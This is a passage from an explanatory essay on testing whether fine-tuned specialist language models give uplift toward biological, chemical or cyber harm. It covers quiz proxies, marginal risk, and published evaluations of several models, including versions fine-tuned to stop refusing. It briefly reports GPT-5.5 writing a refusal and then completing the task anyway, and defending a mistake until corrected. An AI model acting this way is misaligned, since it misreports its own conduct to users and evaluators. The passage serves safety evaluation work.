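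A quiz could become more useful if researchers connected it to trial results. SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. If a trial showed that people failed because a model gave bad advice about a particular method, testers could write questions about that method and check whether newer models still got them wrong. They could then use the results of a few expensive trials to design many cheaper tests.

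Estimating uplift from quiz scores is promising for generalist models, but it would need extra checking for specialist models. If researchers worked out the link between scores and uplift from trials of generalist models, that link might not hold for a model tuned on questions similar to those in the quiz, as Goodhart's law would suggest. At least some of the trials would have to include fine-tuned models.

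### Precaution and its critics

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk tests and concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it attributes this largely to how little the tests can show, and it thinks the results do make such a risk plausible.

Epoch AI is generally doubtful about inferring uplift from quiz scores, but it thinks a model's beating expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test lends special credibility to the claim that the model could help amateurs.

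Many other tests are hard to judge because companies publish so few details. Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy is necessary but says companies also leave out harmless information and have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities. It found no published information on biological risk testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. This matters for specialist models because people often build them from open-weight models like those some of these companies release.

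Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant risk.

The main argument for this kind of precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. SecureBio says that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would cost much more than wrongly restricting a harmless one. If L is the harm from wrongly clearing a dangerous model, C is the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless one, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when

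- p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the break-even chance of danger is 1%. A quiz score could easily raise someone's estimate above 1% without showing that a model is probably dangerous.

The weak point is L, which should include only harm that the restriction would prevent. If a user could get equally good help from another model, restricting the specialist model would prevent very little harm, and the same 1% chance might not justify it.

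Critics argue that proxies overstate the danger because they leave out the physical work. Epoch AI quotes one who calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point", because designs need repeated testing there. It also cites virologists who say a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) says that media reports, often featuring industry and think-tank leaders, helped make the issue a policy priority.

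The Active Site trial partly supports the critics, because models that scored high on biology tests produced no clear gain in the core laboratory tasks. But the trial was too small to show that high scores are meaningless.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, describes the resulting situation as a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). More than nine months after Anthropic added the safeguards, and despite a well-resourced randomized trial, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and the company couldn't make a good enough case that it was low. He expects AI developers to be in this position for a long time. He also worries that if one company slowed down on such uncertain evidence, other people would mostly see it as raising a false alarm.

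## How a fine-tuned specialist's threat is judged in practice

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it had to judge a model that other people would fine-tune. The company's policy on severe risks, its Preparedness Framework, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

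OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and concluded that neither reached High. The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall on the company's own tests, so the conclusion depends on the earlier judgment of o3 being right. High is also about help for novices, but the published tests didn't measure how novices did with the model. Wallace and colleagues say their study was not meant to settle the risk level, which also depends on threat models and safeguards.

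On the second question, OpenAI found that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The answer might have been different a few weeks earlier. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the review, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases made gpt-oss look less risky by comparison, although its abilities had not changed.

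### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. Absolute risk is the total risk with the model in use. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model once it is out. The argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can download an equally good one.

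Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that successive open releases could each pass this comparison and still eventually reach High, or the more severe level called Critical, without any one of them making a clear jump.

Suppose novices using the best open model succeed at some harmful task 1% of the time, and each new release multiplies that chance by 1.1. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points, which no affordable trial could detect. After 25 releases, the chance is 1% × 1.1^25, or about 11%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added very little.

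The baseline does get updated in this way. Before releasing its Code World Model in 2025, Meta compared it with three open models. This baseline included gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released partly because of what was already available. Meta's model mostly scored at or below the best of the three, so it probably didn't advance the frontier.

One remedy is to compare each release with a fixed reference as well as with the latest models. In the example, a limit of 2% would stop the eighth release. In practice the limit would have to be a test score, because nobody could measure such small success rates directly. It would also have to apply to more than one developer, because if only one company stopped at the limit, others could still exceed it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, describes the spread of these models as stretching existing governance frameworks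 to their limits.

### What evaluators tested after gpt-oss

The company Thinking Machines followed part of OpenAI's approach for its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it trained versions that comply with harmful requests, ran them on its hazard tests, and found them comparable to existing open models. The post gives no scores, so outsiders can't check how close the results were. It also describes training the models only to comply, so the test covers the removal of refusals. An attacker could also train the models in biology or hacking.

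Thinking Machines adds to the marginal-risk argument by saying that staying behind the most dangerous open models is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Ease of use matters for specialists because a small model that runs on a laptop could reach more people than a better one that needs a data center.

Meta published far more numbers, including quiz, protocol and hacking scores, but it left out malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future. That assumption is getting weaker. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) reports that an AI engineer with no biology background used a coding agent to fine-tune a genome model in a weekend for about $760. The improvement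 on unseen sequences wasn't statistically significant, so the result is evidence that specialists are easy to make, but not that they are useful.

Government institutes have concentrated on cybersecurity. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about a model it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI measured the model's ability in hacking, software, science and mathematics. For sensitive biology, it measured only how often the model answered and in how much detail, and it says this test does not assess accuracy. It did not test any version with the model's safeguards removed.

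The UK's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability, so the real gap may be slightly smaller, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other fields. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also focuses on hacking. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their overall estimate on a single benchmark.

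These assessments provide little evidence about biology and chemistry. CAISI's biology result for GLM-5.2 comes from a refusal test, and the chemistry figures that Reflection AI reported for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are WMDP scores. Neither shows how well a version fine-tuned on chemistry would do at a practical task.

Refusal rates are easy to publish for many models at once. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, which refused from under 10% to almost 100% of dangerous queries. These rates are useful for comparing safeguards, but a model that answers everything can still be wrong. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, separates compliance from uplift for this reason and notes that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". A badly trained specialist that never refused would look like one of the most dangerous models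 on a refusal test.

SecureBio's work on gpt-oss is still the clearest case of an outside group testing a fine-tuned open language model. It included agentic tasks and manual probing as well as question sets. Biological AI models get even less attention, and Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that their developers ran biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

Specialist models can be tested on more than the usual knowledge questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a closed life-sciences model, lists two protocol tests and several prediction tasks alongside such questions.

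### GPT-5.5 on quizzes and agentic tasks

SecureBio had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. GPT-5.5 is a generalist, but SecureBio's assessment of it is a good example of how to read quiz and agentic results together.

The model beat every human expert on all four question sets, apart from one expert who had answered only two questions. It scored 52.0% on virology troubleshooting, 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on work with selected pathogens, and 53.2% on rare expert knowledge. It refused almost no questions in the first three sets and about 5% in the fourth.

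SecureBio calls the agentic results strong but less conclusive. On the three tasks in ABC-Bench, the model did at least as well as its predecessor and better than the median expert, but did not set a record. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks for simple mistakes, such as bad indentation in its code. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks that involve designing proteins with other AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could say little about its ability.

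Some arithmetic shows how quickly refusals make a result useless. If a model refuses a share r of attempts and scores s on the rest, its score without any refusals would lie somewhere between

- lowest: (1 − r) × s
- highest: (1 − r) × s + r

Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it refuses 23% of attempts, the share SecureBio found on one ABC-Bench task, its success rate without refusals could be anywhere from 54% to 77%. If it refuses 90%, the range is 7% to 97%. The lower figure in each range assumes the model would have failed every attempt it refused, and the higher figure assumes it would have succeeded on all of them.

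Even counting refusals was difficult because GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it couldn't help, offered a safer alternative, and then completed part or all of the original task. On one ABLE task, it wrote a refusal in every run and still scored points.

SecureBio also had three biologists spend about 22 hours questioning the model. It correctly interpreted figures from an unpublished study, but it misread a published paper and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out. SecureBio concluded that the model's tendency to withhold practical detail probably limits how much it helps novices, but that the model might still help experts plan.

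For a later model, OpenAI supplied an unreleased variant without biological safeguards, which avoids much of the refusal problem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on this variant and on others with some or all of the safeguards switched on. These tests let SecureBio examine the model's ability and its safeguards separately.

### A test sequence for a specialist

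Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. No sequence of tests will settle that question for a fine-tuned specialist, but evaluators can rule out the explanations for its scores that are cheaper to check before they pay for expensive tests.

1. Test a non-refusing version of the base model as the control, so that nobody credits the chemistry training with abilities the original model already had.
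2. Ask unpublished questions in at least two formats, such as multiple choice and short written answers, to rule out memorized answers and skill at a single format.
3. Set protocol tasks on harmless procedures, since knowledge can improve without any improvement in troubleshooting. Include some procedures that are already correct, to catch a model that finds fault with everything.
4. Set agentic tasks with tools, both with and without a written protocol. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that strong open-weight models often produced a workable analysis but failed to deliver the final file, perhaps because of weak tool use and error recovery more than missing knowledge. Withholding the protocol matters because it cost the open-weight models tested by Zhong and colleagues so much of their score.
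5. Give the same tasks to a leading open generalist, and a sample of them to people who have only the internet. A specialist can be much better than its base model and still worse than something anyone can download.
6. Run a small human trial if the specialist can do something useful that the generalist can't and that people can't easily manage with the internet.

Liu and colleagues recommend fully automated scoring where possible, then grading by a model that testers have checked for reliability, and human grading with a clear marking scheme only as a last resort. They also suggest choosing tasks that follow one another in a longer process. This would help in judging specialists, since a model may do well at one step and leave the user stuck at the next.

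Testers can stop early, but only if the earlier tests were large enough. Finding no gain on 50 protocol problems is weak evidence that there is none. Testers can also compare the specialist with a generalist earlier in the process if they already have the generalist's scores.

### Cost and the hazard of making the model

Running the models is cheap compared with the rest of the evaluation. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten DeepSeek attempts would cost about $12, and a small specialist model would probably be cheap to run too.

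Writing good questions is expensive. METR estimated that the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, or about $1,200 each. At that rate, 100 new questions of similar quality might cost $120,000. Testers could reuse them on many models as long as the questions stayed private. Because a laboratory trial can cost nearly $2 million, few specialist models will ever go through one.

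Nobody could put every fine-tuned model through all six steps, so evaluators have to choose which ones to test. The training data may be a better guide than the quiz score. The studies of small models suggest that training on protocols or records of tool use can improve a model's practical work, while training on quiz questions mostly doesn't. An evaluator with limited money could start with models trained on protocols or tool-use records, when their developers disclose the training data.

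Unlike testing a specialist that is already public, creating one to test produces a new dangerous model that somebody could steal or leak. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private and described the training only in general terms, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A safer option is to train a specialist in a harmless neighboring subject and measure how much the training improves its protocols and tool use. This would show what the method can do, but not what the dangerous knowledge would add. Meta made a similar substitution in one of its private tests, with 400 questions about 15 low-risk organisms that resemble high-risk ones. As precautions, Righetti and colleagues chose a model that other public models already outperform, showed a draft to AI companies and government institutes, and offered to delay publication.

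Before fine-tuning a model on hazardous knowledge, testers should ask whether any result would change a decision. If a freely available generalist already does better than the specialist plausibly could, there is little reason to build the specialist.

### Two invented specialists

Suppose two people fine-tune the non-refusing version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. One trains it on quiz questions and textbooks, and the other on laboratory procedures and records of failed experiments. All the numbers here are made up.

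| Test | Base model | Quiz specialist | Protocol specialist | Open generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public quiz, 408 questions | 45% | 65% | 50% | 77% |
| Unpublished questions, written answers | 25% | 29% | 30% | 48% |
| 200 protocol problems | 20% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 40 agentic tasks, protocol supplied | 15% | 15% | 30% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the first row would rank the quiz specialist as the greater threat by 15 points. They might not notice that the protocol specialist had changed, because a five-point gain on 408 questions has a margin of error of about seven points if we treat the two scores as independent.

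The quiz specialist's lead disappears when the questions are new and require written answers, so memorization or skill at the quiz format probably explains much of its gain. It is also no better than the base model at protocols. A test of 200 problems could miss a real gain of up to about eight points, but there is no sign of the 20-point gain that the quiz suggested.

The protocol specialist's 15-point gain on protocols is probably real, because the margin of error is about nine points. If the test had only 52 problems, as TroubleshootingBench does, the margin would be about 17 points and the same gain could be due to chance. The specialist's agentic result is weaker evidence, because a rise from six to 12 completed tasks out of 40 could easily be due to chance.

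The rankings of real models also change from one test to another. In Meta's tests, Qwen3-Coder scored higher than Code World Model on WMDP's biology questions (83.2% to 78.1%) but lower on finding errors in protocols (12.5% to 17.7%). Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on the biology questions (86.4% and 86.3%), but on the protocol test they scored 15.9% and 25.0%. These are general-purpose models, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of material could make the two abilities diverge further.

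In the last column, the generalist solves 100 of the 200 protocol problems and the protocol specialist solves 70. If the generalist also solves all of those 70, the specialist adds little to what people can already download, and testers could reasonably stop. But if the generalist gets 30 of those 70 wrong, a user with both models could solve up to 130, provided they could tell which answer to trust. Those 30 problems would then deserve a close look, and perhaps a small trial.

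With 20 people in each group, the trial would have about a 75% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 60%, by a standard approximation, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%. A negative result would therefore not show that the model is harmless. Observing where people went wrong might be more informative than the success rates.

Suppose an evaluator can afford only one trial and uses the quiz to decide which specialist gets it. The quiz specialist is chosen, and its users do no better than people with the base model. The evaluator has spent the trial money on a false alarm, and students may have gone without a useful chemistry tutor during the trial. The result could also falsely reassure people that small specialists are harmless in general, and the protocol specialist, which scored lower on the quiz, could then be released without a trial.

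One of the two mistakes is easier to fix than the other. The developer can release the quiz specialist as soon as the trial ends. If the protocol specialist later turns out to help people with something dangerous, its developer can take down the download page, but anyone with a copy can keep using it and fine-tune it further.
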